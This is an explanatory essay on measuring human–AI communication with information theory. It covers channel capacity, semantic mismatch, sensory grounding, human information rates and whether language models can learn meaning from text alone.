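# Translating meaning between humans and AI systems: channel capacity, semantic mismatch and ontology alignment

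## What translation between a human and an AI involves, and how information theory measures it

Translation between a human and an AI system means mapping one agent's concepts or messages onto the other's while preserving what they refer to, or at least what they are for. A person learns about the world through eyes, ears and skin and stores what they learn in a brain, while an AI system takes in text, camera images or sensor readings and stores what it learns as numbers in a neural network running on chips. The two therefore have different substrates, the physical systems that carry a mind or a model. They may also differ in ontology, the set of things, properties and relations an agent uses to describe the world. Despite these differences, people and AI systems talk to each other in ordinary words, and much of the time it works.

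The usual tools for measuring how well translation between a human and an AI works come from information theory, a branch of mathematics that began with Shannon's (1948) work on telegraphs and telephones in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. These tools are powerful, but they leave out meaning, which translation has to preserve.

### From a cup to a grasp

Suppose a woman sits at a kitchen table with a household robot standing opposite her and two cups between them. She wants the cup on her left. Light from the cup reaches her eyes, her brain forms a concept (that cup, the one to my left), and she puts the concept into words, saying "the left one, please". A microphone picks up the sound, and software turns it back into words. From these words, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which serves as the robot's version of the concept. The robot then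 moves its arm towards a cup. The chain runs from world to sensor to concept to words on the woman's side, across a link (here, sound), and then from words to concept to action on the robot's side. In a chat with a language model, the link is an internet connection and the action is usually a written reply. When the AI does the talking, the same chain runs from the AI to the human.

Something can go wrong at every stage, and all the woman sees is the wrong cup.

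Shannon's model covers the middle of this chain. An information source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and a channel carries the signal and may add noise. A receiver then rebuilds the message for its destination, a person or a machine. More recent work has extended the model at both ends. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put the speaker's intended meaning at one end and the listener's inferred meaning at the other. The utterance lies between them, and both parties share a context.

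### Three levels, and why Shannon kept to one

The mathematician Warren Weaver sorted the problems of communication into three levels in the essay that opens Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely the symbols convey the sender's intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is whether the received meaning changes the receiver's conduct in the way the sender hoped. In the kitchen example, these levels correspond to whether the robot picked up the words, whether it took them to refer to the cup she had in mind, and whether the cup ends up in her hand.

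A message can succeed at one level and fail at another. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (Shao, Cao and Gündüz, 2022) describes a farmer who tells his grandchild that the apple looks good, while the child thinks of the phone. The child receives every symbol correctly but misunderstands the message. This is a semantic mismatch, a difference between what the sender means by a correctly received message and what the receiver takes it to mean. In the paper's other example, Bob says that Carol does not like carrots, and Ted passes this on to Alice as "Carol dislikes carrots". The changed wording is an error at Level A but not at Level B, because the meaning is preserved.

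Shannon dealt only with Level A because the designer of a telephone line does not know what people will say over it. The line has to carry any message they might choose, so its design depends on how many messages are possible and how probable each one is. In Weaver's example, there are only two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A single on-or-off signal is enough to pick between them, so either choice carries one unit of information. Information in this sense measures what the sender could have said and is unrelated to how much the message means.

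This was a decision about scope, and Weaver did not think it made the theory irrelevant to meaning. He pointed out that Levels B and C can use only the signal accuracy that Level A makes possible, so any limit at Level A also limits the levels above it. He also proposed adding two boxes to Shannon's diagram, one for "semantic noise" (distortions of meaning that the source does not intend) and one for a "semantic receiver" that decodes the message a second time, but he gave no mathematics for either. Later work has tried to supply some. *Semantic Communication Through the Lens of Context-Dependent Channel Modeling* (2026) proposes formulas for a link's capacity to carry meanings, and *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) does so for actions.

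### Uncertainty, information and capacity

The basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about which message is coming:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X stands for the message, p(x) is the probability of each possible message x, and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely messages have an entropy of 1 bit, and sixteen have 4 bits. One of Shannon's examples has four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which give an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the most common symbol has the code 0 and the others have 10, 110 and 111, a long message uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per symbol, and no code can average fewer. If all four symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits. Entropy therefore depends on the prior, the probabilities that an agent assigns before the message arrives.

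Now let Y be what the receiver gets. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Shannon called it equivocation, and gave it a concrete reading. Imagine an observer who can see both what went in and what came out, and who sends corrections to the receiver over a separate line. H(X|Y) is the smallest capacity which that line can have if the corrections are to remove practically all the errors. Subtracting this remainder from the original uncertainty gives the mutual information:

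I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Counting correct symbols can overstate how much information a channel carries. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. On average, 990 digits a second arrive correctly, but the receiver doesn't know which ones are wrong. That uncertainty reduces the information by 0.081 bits per digit, so the true rate is 919 bits a second. Shannon gives the extreme case of a line so noisy that its output is unrelated to its input. About half the digits will still be right by chance, but the line transmits no information, and tossing a coin at the receiving end would work equally well.

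The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y)

If a binary link flips 11% of its digits at random, the remaining uncertainty about each digit is −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits. The capacity is one bit minus this uncertainty, or about half a bit per use.

Shannon proved that at any rate below capacity, which is half a bit per use on this link, codes exist that make errors arbitrarily rare. Simple repetition also reduces errors, but it needs ever lower speeds to push them towards zero. Sending each digit three times and taking the majority cuts the error rate on this link from 11% to about 3.4%, but it also cuts the speed by two thirds. Shannon's proof averages the error over a large family of codes. If the average is tiny, at least one code in the family must be that good, though the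 proof does not identify which one. Above capacity, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare. If a source produces H bits per second and the link has a capacity of C bits per second, at least H − C bits per second remain uncertain at the receiver.

For human–AI conversation, the theorem's conditions matter more than its formula. Good codes work on long blocks, so both sides must accept delay. More importantly, both sides must have the same codebook. Shao and colleagues write that the two ends of a Shannon link must agree beforehand on how probable each message is, how messages turn into bits, and how those bits turn into signals that can withstand noise. Engineers can arrange this because they build both ends. Someone typing to a language model did not design its decoder and cannot alter it mid-conversation. They can change only their own wording, which is how Shao and colleagues describe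 prompt writing.

In written chat, moreover, the link hardly ever garbles a character, so there is little left to study about how accurately it transmits bits. These measures become more interesting when applied to other stages of the chain, for instance between what a speaker means and the words she picks, or between those words and a network's activations. They can be applied between any two stages.

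### Two limits on any receiver

The data processing inequality concerns three quantities in a row, X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only by way of Y. In that case

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

and so no processing of Y, however clever, can add information about X. The proof in Xie's *Lecture 4*, from a course on information theory at Duke University, takes a couple of lines. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X can be split in two ways, as I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) or as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Once Y is given, Z has nothing to add, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The term I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative. The inequality follows.

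If a language model has only a speaker's words to go on, its activations hold no more information about what she intends than the words do, whatever the model's size. The same limit applies at each step when a message passes through several readers. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without making clear whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant writes as though the ministry should carry it out. The ministry's own assistant takes the letter for an order and summarises it for the minister. However carefully the minister reads the summary, it is no longer possible to tell that the original request was ambiguous, because the first assistant removed the ambiguity.

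This limit does not hold when the listener has information about the speaker's meaning from a source other than her words. A robot may see which cup the woman is looking at, for example, or remember which one she used yesterday. Such side information can even make words informative when they would be uninformative alone. In Xie's example, two fair coins are tossed, and seeing the second reveals nothing about the first. But for someone who already knows the total number of heads, seeing the second coin provides half a bit of information, on average, about the first. Similarly, an expression like "the other one" means almost nothing to a stranger but is quite precise to someone who has followed the conversation.

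Processing does not have to lose anything that matters, either. The number of heads in a long run of tosses contains all the information in the full record about whether the coin is biased. A translation may likewise discard most of what a speaker has in mind and still keep everything the other side needs.

The other limit, Fano's inequality, turns leftover uncertainty into mistakes. Let X have n possible values, and let Pₑ be the probability that the receiver, after seeing Y, guesses X wrongly. Then

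H(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(X|Y)

where H(Pₑ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability Pₑ. The idea behind it is simple enough. To correct a receiver's guess, one must first tell the receiver whether it is wrong, which takes H(Pₑ) bits on average. If it is wrong, one must also point out which of the other n − 1 values is the true one, and that takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits. The leftover uncertainty cannot be greater than this total. A rougher version is handier for calculation:

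Pₑ ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ n

If a speaker might mean any of sixteen things with equal probability (4 bits) and her words convey 2 of those bits, the rough version of Fano's inequality puts the error rate at 25% or more, and the full version at about 29% or more. The rough version is useless when there are only two possibilities. For the link that flips 11% of its digits, it gives a negative number, while the full version gives exactly 11%. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call Fano's inequality the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving impossibility results, and arguably still the most versatile and widespread. Cheng and Cotterell apply it to speakers' meanings instead of signals.

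### Always wrong, with nothing lost

Fano's inequality implies that any receiver will make errors if a lot of uncertainty about the message remains after the signal arrives. The converse doesn't hold, because low remaining uncertainty guarantees only that *some* receiver could get the message right, and the actual receiver may read it differently.

In the kitchen example, the robot faces the woman and interprets "left" and "right" from its own side of the table, so it always grasps the opposite cup from the one she asks for. An onlooker who had noticed the reversal could tell with certainty from the robot's choice which cup she wanted, so H(X|Y) is zero. If she asks for each cup equally often, the mutual information between her meaning and the robot's reading is 1 bit, the highest value possible here, even though the robot is wrong every time.

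Mutual information measures how reliably words and meanings go together, but not whether the pairings are correct. Corominas-Murtra, Fortuny and Solé (2010), in *Towards a mathematical theory of meaningful communication*, illustrate this with a listener who hears "fire" as "water" and "water" as "fire". In the two-word case, the mutual information is 1 − H(ε), where ε is the probability of a misreading. It is the same when the listener is always right (ε = 0) as when the listener is always wrong (ε = 1), and both values are twice that of a listener who errs 11% of the time. The problem is worse with larger vocabularies. Ten words can be paired with ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same mutual information, and only one of those pairings is correct.

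Shannon knew this, and it was harmless for his purposes. If a channel always turns a given signal into the same other signal, and never turns two different signals into the same one, the receiver can undo the change by applying the inverse function. Shannon called this effect distortion to distinguish it from noise. This approach works for a telephone line, which an engineer can test from both ends, but the robot cannot undo a reversal that nobody has told it about.

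Corominas-Murtra and colleagues propose a corrected measure called consistent information. In the two-word case it is the mutual information multiplied by the probability of a correct reading, (1 − ε)(1 − H(ε)). The reversed robot now scores zero, as it should, and the 11% link scores about 0.45 bits. The correction is still imperfect, because a listener who is wrong 85% of the time scores about 0.06 bits, while one who guesses at random and is right half the time scores zero. It seems better to report separately how much information got through and how often the reading was correct.

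High channel capacity does not guarantee that the receiver reconstructs the intended meaning, because, as Abbaschian notes, each party encodes and decodes by private rules that the other cannot inspect. But if the capacity is small enough, Fano's inequality guarantees errors whatever rules the parties use, as Weaver's remark about Level A would lead one to expect. Abbaschian's conclusion that capacity does not by itself constrain the gap between intended and reconstructed meaning is therefore slightly too strong.

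### Lost bits, a wrong dictionary, a missing concept

A robot arm might bring back the wrong cup for at least three different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

A boiling kettle may have drowned out the word "left". In that case, bits have been lost, and the remedies are the ones Shannon studied: repeating the message, adding redundancy or finding a better channel. Every message sent while the kettle is boiling needs this extra effort.

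The robot may also have a wrong dictionary, such as the one that reverses left and right. Repeating the request more loudly doesn't help. Correcting the dictionary takes little information and is needed only once. One bit is enough for two words ("you have these the wrong way round"), and about 44 bits identify the right pairing for sixteen words. Noticing the error is harder, because when the woman asks for left and right equally often, her requests are statistically the same whether the robot's dictionary is correct or reversed. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a cup pushed back across the table. Asking the robot whether it understands is not conclusive either. Weaver observed that a person who answers "Certainly, I do" to the question "Do you now understand me?" may not have understood the question. He thought that words closely tied to action, such as "yes", reduce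 this problem to a tolerable size but never quite remove it.

The last possibility is that the robot lacks the concept. The woman asks for "the good cup", meaning the one her family keeps for guests. The robot's ontology covers position, colour, size and whether a cup is broken, but not whether a family reserves it for guests. The robot takes "good" to mean intact, and there are four intact cups on the shelf. If each is equally likely to be the guest cup, 2 bits of uncertainty remain and the robot's best guess is wrong three times out of four. Remapping its words to its existing concepts would not help, because none of them matches what she means. This is also a loss of information, since the mutual information between her meaning and the robot's concept falls short, but it happens after the words have arrived correctly, so a better link would not prevent it.

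She can get around the gap by saying "the one at the far end of the shelf", which uses a distinction that the robot does have. This gets her the cup today, but the robot still lacks her concept, so if someone rearranges the shelf overnight, the same instruction will fetch the wrong cup tomorrow. How much this matters depends on what she wants the cup for. If she only wants a drink, any of the four will do. Abbaschian counts a divergence in meaning as a misunderstanding only if it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker sought. The theory of goal-oriented communication similarly defines a successful exchange as one that achieves its goal.

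## What each side senses, and how fast a human can pass it on

Before the woman at the kitchen table speaks, she and the robot have different information about the cups. She can feel that the one in front of her is hot, and the robot's camera can read the maker's mark on the side facing away from her. Information theory can treat each sensor as another channel, with the state of the world, W, as input and the reading, S, as output. The mutual information I(W;S) is then the number of bits the reading supplies about the world.

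### When one sensor contains another

One sensor is a degraded copy of another if someone with the better reading could produce the poorer one from it without looking at the world again. A black-and-white print of a colour photograph is an example. The chain is W → S₁ → S₂, where W is the world, S₁ is the richer reading and S₂ is the poorer one, so by the data processing inequality S₂ cannot supply more bits about the world than S₁. The step from S₁ to S₂ can add randomness, such as specks on the print, as long as the specks do not depend on W. The side with S₁ can then do anything that S₂ makes possible, by degrading its own reading and acting on the result.

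Red-green colour blindness comes close to this. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, it affects around 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European descent, who can tell fewer colours apart and confuse, for example, red with brown or pink with grey. Suppose someone draws one of four crayons at random: red, brown, pink or grey. A viewer with full colour vision gets 2 bits from seeing the crayon, and a viewer who confuses both pairs gets 1. The first viewer can work out what the second one sees, but not the other way round. Colour-blind people still learn to name colours, so a conversation between the two viewers may never reveal the missing bit.

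Two sensors are complementary when neither reading can stand in for the other. Let a cup be red or blue and also hot or cold, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot's camera supplies one bit (the colour), and the woman's hand, if she keeps her eyes shut, supplies a different one (the temperature). Together they have 2 bits. In general,

I(W;S₁,S₂) = I(W;S₁) + I(W;S₂|S₁)

and the last term is what the second sensor adds for someone who already has the first. It is zero if S₂ is a degraded copy of S₁. If each sensor adds something to the other, neither contains the other. (Two identical noisy cameras also add to each other, because averaging their pictures removes some of the noise, but that gain has nothing to do with sensing different things.) Comparing totals doesn't settle the matter. A camera that distinguishes a thousand colours supplies about 10 bits and a hot-or-cold sensor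 only one, yet the camera gives no warning of a hot handle.

Human senses are partly redundant and partly complementary. Shape reaches both the eyes and the fingers, while colour reaches only the eyes.

A language model trained only on text has no sensors of its own. Information about the world reaches it through writers' senses and then their words, so what it knows about the smell of coffee is a degraded copy of what those writers collectively knew. But its knowledge complements that of an individual user, who has smelled coffee but has read almost none of the model's training text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training text of a model like GPT-3 at the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading.

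A model with cameras and microphones can take in sights and sounds directly, including ones nobody has described. It still depends on text to learn about taste, smell, touch and the feel of one's own muscles.

### How much of the senses gets into text

The data processing inequality limits what a text-trained model can know about sensory matters, but it doesn't show how close a model gets to that limit. Xu and colleagues measured this for about 4,442 words, using two existing sets of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people had rated words on seven scales not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine the thing is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience each concept through six senses (touch, hearing, smell, sight, taste and sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. The researchers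 gave matching instructions to four language models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google), ran each model four times, and correlated its ratings with the human ones.

People don't agree perfectly about such things either, so the study also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another. The researchers found no evidence that the model agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales (four models, seven scales), 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily actions. GPT-4 did best by a wide margin, getting this result on all seven general scales, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of action.

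A second analysis compared the relationships between words, such as whether a model's ratings place pasta closer to noodles than to roses. Agreement with people was again highest on the general scales. For the two OpenAI models, agreement was slightly lower on the senses and much lower on bodily actions. The two Google models did about equally poorly on both, so in this analysis only the OpenAI models support the study's main claim that agreement is lowest for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom put movements into words, or that knowing about movement depends more on having a body.

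Training on images seems to help models agree with human ratings. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, and their gains over GPT-3.5 and PaLM were larger on scales more closely tied to sight. How closely a scale was tied to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% in Gemini's. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies had published little about how they trained any of them. The results for taste suggest that some of these other changes contributed too. Taste has practically no correlation with sight in the human ratings, yet GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste fell short of people's agreement with each other by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4's by just 0.05.

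All four models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems know. The test also has a limit that better models would not remove, because a model can rate "flower" highly for smell once it has learned that people smell flowers, even if it can't tell a rose from a lily by scent.

### Colour words in people born blind

People blind from birth also provide evidence about what language can supply, and they lack only one sense. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind know that two bananas are probably the same colour and can explain why. This contradicts an old intuition, which the National Eye Institute (2021) traces back to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could memorise the fact that marigolds are yellow but would never understand colour in any depth.

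Much of this knowledge concerns how colours relate to each other and to the things that have them. *Consensus Paper* notes that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. Blind and sighted adults also judge the similarity of visual verbs and adjectives, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", in virtually the same way, according to research reviewed in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Blind people do not seem to treat such words as purely abstract, since their brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to "freedom". Their brains also respond differently to "rainbow" than to "rain", which blind people can feel.

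In a study that Inverse describes, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups did equally well on most of the tasks. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that while both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, only the sighted group judged bears to be bigger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind people agree with sighted people more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured things whose colour serves no purpose.

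A plausible interpretation is that language passes on what people have reason to mention. People discuss why stop signs are red, but hardly anyone remarks that a bear is bigger than a cow, because everyone who has seen both already knows. If so, a text-trained model should have more gaps in its knowledge of things too obvious to write down than of exotic sensations, which writers describe at length.

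The comparison between blind speakers and language models is limited. A blind person can connect words about sight to touch, hearing and the experience of moving around, but a model trained only on text has none of these. The success of blind speakers shows that language can make up for one missing sense in someone who has the others, not that it can make up for the lack of all of them.

### Ten bits a second

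People take in information much faster than they can pass it on through speech or action. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the senses gather data at about a billion bits per second, while human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second.

Their standard example is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or ten characters if a word has five. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so

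2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce something like 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which works out to about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The count includes only differences that matter to the task, so hitting the right key after 91 milliseconds instead of 92 adds nothing.

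Human information rates are low even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second before making any turns. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits per second, and another, who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, managed about 5. Estimates are 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in a brief display. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and individual tasks can differ from it by a factor of several.

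The billion comes from the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to colour and daylight. A cone's voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a channel with this kind of noise gives log₂(100²) × 20, or about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million cones, which gives a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve, which carries the signal out of the eye, has a capacity of only about 100 million bits per second, since it has a million fibres, each of which can fire about 50 times a second at roughly 2 bits a time.

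Zheng and Meister call the ratio of a billion to ten, or 100 million, the "sifting number", and write that it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. The ratio depends on where one measures. The billion is a capacity that assumes every cone receives a strong, independent signal, but neighbouring cones in a real kitchen receive nearly the same signal. According to an estimate from the 1950s, which *Vision* (2025) repeats, people recognise about 40 bits a second out of about a megabyte a second that leaves the eye, which is still a very large ratio of 200,000.

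For speech, Coupé and colleagues' 2019 analysis of recordings in 17 languages gave a higher figure, 39 bits per second. As Zheng and Meister explain, this is the information per syllable multiplied by the number of syllables per second, and the two offset each other. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable talk more slowly. Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that the figure still includes much of the redundancy in language. If English carries 1 bit per character, a lecturer speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute delivers only about 13 bits per second, so the true rate of speech may well lie between 13 and 39 bits per second. The rate also depends on the speaker. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that people reading a text in their second language conveyed its information at a substantially lower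 rate.

### What the critics say the count leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the 10-bit figure omits the unconscious signals that keep people upright, let them walk and help them recover from a trip. Counting these would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces, estimated the bit rate of posture. If each of 14 groups of joints can take 10 positions, sampled 10 times a second, describing the body takes 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This calculation assumes that all positions are equally likely and that each group's position is independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real bodies are far more predictable, so the actual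 rate would be lower. Sauerbrei's objection is still reasonable, but Zheng and Meister would not count most of those bits, because they make no difference to the task.

For communication, the narrower count is mostly the right one, since standing upright is not a message. But a glance towards a cup or a hesitation before a word may be involuntary and still help a listener who notices it. A robot with a camera could therefore gather information about the woman faster than she can express herself, though this information may not count as a message. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises the same question about implants that read brain activity, which might pick up one of several words the person is considering, or an action she is about to cancel. On Jiang's account, such a signal becomes communication only when the person selects it and confirms that she wants to express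 it.

It is also unclear whether thought itself runs at 10 bits per second or only the behaviour that researchers can measure. Elon Musk's company Neuralink is building brain implants partly on the premise that fingers are too slow to keep up with the mind. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second with or without electrodes, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that no amount of neural engineering may overcome the limit. Jiang is more cautious because all existing estimates come from people acting through their ordinary bodies. There could be a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and experiments would be needed to find its speed. The cubing and memory results are evidence against a much faster stream, but they too measure only what people could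 later reproduce.

### An hour of speech and a yes/no answer

How fast a person can pass information to a machine depends heavily on the input device. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people achieved about 5 to 6 bits per second when pointing with a mouse, and less than half a bit per second with a brain–computer interface.

| Route from person to machine | Bits per second | Where the figure comes from |
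|---|---|---|
| Speech, 17 languages | 39, with some redundancy left in | Coupé and colleagues, via Zheng and Meister |
| Spoken English, 160 words a minute | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Mouse | 4.8 to 6.4 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
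| Brainfingers interface | 0.3 to 0.5 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| One yes/no label every ten seconds | at most 0.1 | one bit divided by ten seconds |

The last row concerns preference labels, which developers use to train language models. A person looks at two replies and marks the better one. The label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit on average, and less if the developer could have guessed it. When one value has a probability of 90%, the label carries about 0.47 bits.

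An hour of speech carries about 140,000 bits at 39 bits per second, or about 47,000 at the lower rate of 13 bits per second. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, so a person would have to give at least 140,000 labels to supply 140,000 bits, which would take about 390 hours at ten seconds each. Richer questions can yield more bits per answer. Ranking four replies can yield up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and a written comment of 100 characters can yield about 100 bits.

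However, these upper limits apply to different kinds of information. The bits in speech cover every choice of wording on every subject, while all the information in a label is about which reply the person prefers. A few dozen well-chosen labels could reveal more about the person's preferences among replies than an hour of talk about the weather.

AI systems can send text to people much faster than people can send it back. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent writes 60 words a second. Measured the same way as typing, that is 300 bits per second, as much as thirty expert typists produce. Someone who reads at 28 to 45 bits per second would need roughly seven to eleven hours to read one hour of its output. Twenty such agents would produce 6,000 bits per second, in line with Zheng and Meister's expectation of machines that think at kilobits per second. They note that tournament organisers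 for the video game StarCraft let machines compete with people only after slowing the machines' actions to a rate that humans can sustain. Someone who works with fast agents can also slow them down, or rely on summaries and samples, which leave things out.

### Why few bits can carry a large meaning

A low rate limits how many alternatives a person can choose between in a given time, but not how much each one contains, as in Weaver's example of choosing between the King James Bible and the word "Yes". Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 recipes of any length if both sides already have the recipes. When the woman asks her robot for "the lentil soup", she doesn't have to send the recipe. Jiang describes ordinary conversation in the same way, with two speakers who share a language, a history and a situation using a short sentence to index and update what they share.

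This also makes the one-bit limit on labels less restrictive. In Twenty Questions, twenty yes/no answers can single out one of about a million things if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half. Similarly, a model that already encodes a good range of ideas about what people might want could, in principle, find the right one with few labels, while a model without them would have to build it from scratch, one bit at a time.

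Zheng and Meister apply the same reasoning to people with disabilities. A paralysed person could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few words ("Siri: sip beer") if the machine predicts the most likely requests. A computer can describe the objects and people in a scene aloud to a blind person, which takes only a few bits per second, instead of trying to feed a camera image into the eye.

Recoding puts more bits into each unit a person holds in mind, whereas shared knowledge lets the same number of bits refer to something larger. *Representational recoding and capacity limits* treats the mind as holding a roughly fixed number of units at once, so its effective capacity grows with the information in each unit. Someone who learns to hear three binary digits as a single digit from 0 to 7 can hold 21 binary digits in seven units.

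Acquiring shared knowledge takes far more bits than using it. A language model acquires much of this knowledge from text during training, so a short message works well when the model has learned from text roughly what the speaker has learned from experience, and when her words narrow down her meaning far enough. It works less well for things that people rarely write down. "Hold it like an egg" has 19 characters, or about 20 bits. To anyone who has handled eggs, it calls up a grip, a pressure and the feel of a shell about to crack. A robot whose model learned about eggs only from text has the information that they break, but it still has to find out how hard to squeeze.

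## How much of a speaker's meaning the words carry

The robot in the egg example had at least read about eggs. There is an older dispute about whether a machine can learn what words mean from reading alone, and its best-known argument uses an octopus as an example.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and replies in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object, so it sends something B used to say in similar cases,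 such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to turn some sticks into a weapon, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to achieve with those expressions. The intents concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Training text contains only the expressions, so adding more of it doesn't show a learner the intents.

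Bender and Koller's claim is narrower than it may sound. They grant that a learner could get meaning from text combined with photographs, or with records of whether a conversation succeeded, to the extent that such data reflect what the speakers intended. They also accept that a large collection of programs includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a piece of code should output for a given input. A learner able to recognise these tests could use them to work out what code does. They count this as partial grounding, a link to something beyond form. But unit tests are text too, and ordinary prose may contain something similar.

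### What a learner can get from true statements

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner can get from hints they call assertions, which are statements that two expressions have the same value in a given context. A programmer might assert that 2+2 equals 4, and an English speaker might say that this cat is the cat Mary owns. Their hypothetical learner can ask about any two expressions in any context and always gets a true answer. To succeed, it must represent expressions in a way that shows which of them have equal values in which contexts, but it doesn't need to know what the values are.

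If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It runs through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's position as the representation. Expressions with equal values therefore get the same representation.

This can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programs in which a function compares a number n with a hidden threshold and returns "True" if n is smaller. The threshold may be infinite, so that the function always returns "True". A learner that has tried every number up to 1,000 and got "True" each time cannot tell an infinite threshold from one of 1,001. However many numbers it tests, a larger finite threshold remains possible, so the learner can never be certain that the function and the word "True" mean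 the same thing.

The failure depends on requiring perfect accuracy over an unlimited range. Merrill and colleagues note that if the numbers have an upper limit, a learner can find the threshold quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A person restricted to the same questions would also fail. The proofs don't cover natural languages, which Merrill and colleagues expect to be, if anything, harder to learn than code.

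Meanings that depend on context are also harder for actual models to learn. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained language models on artificial languages. The models learned relations between meanings well when the meanings were the same in every context, but did worse when the researchers changed only that.

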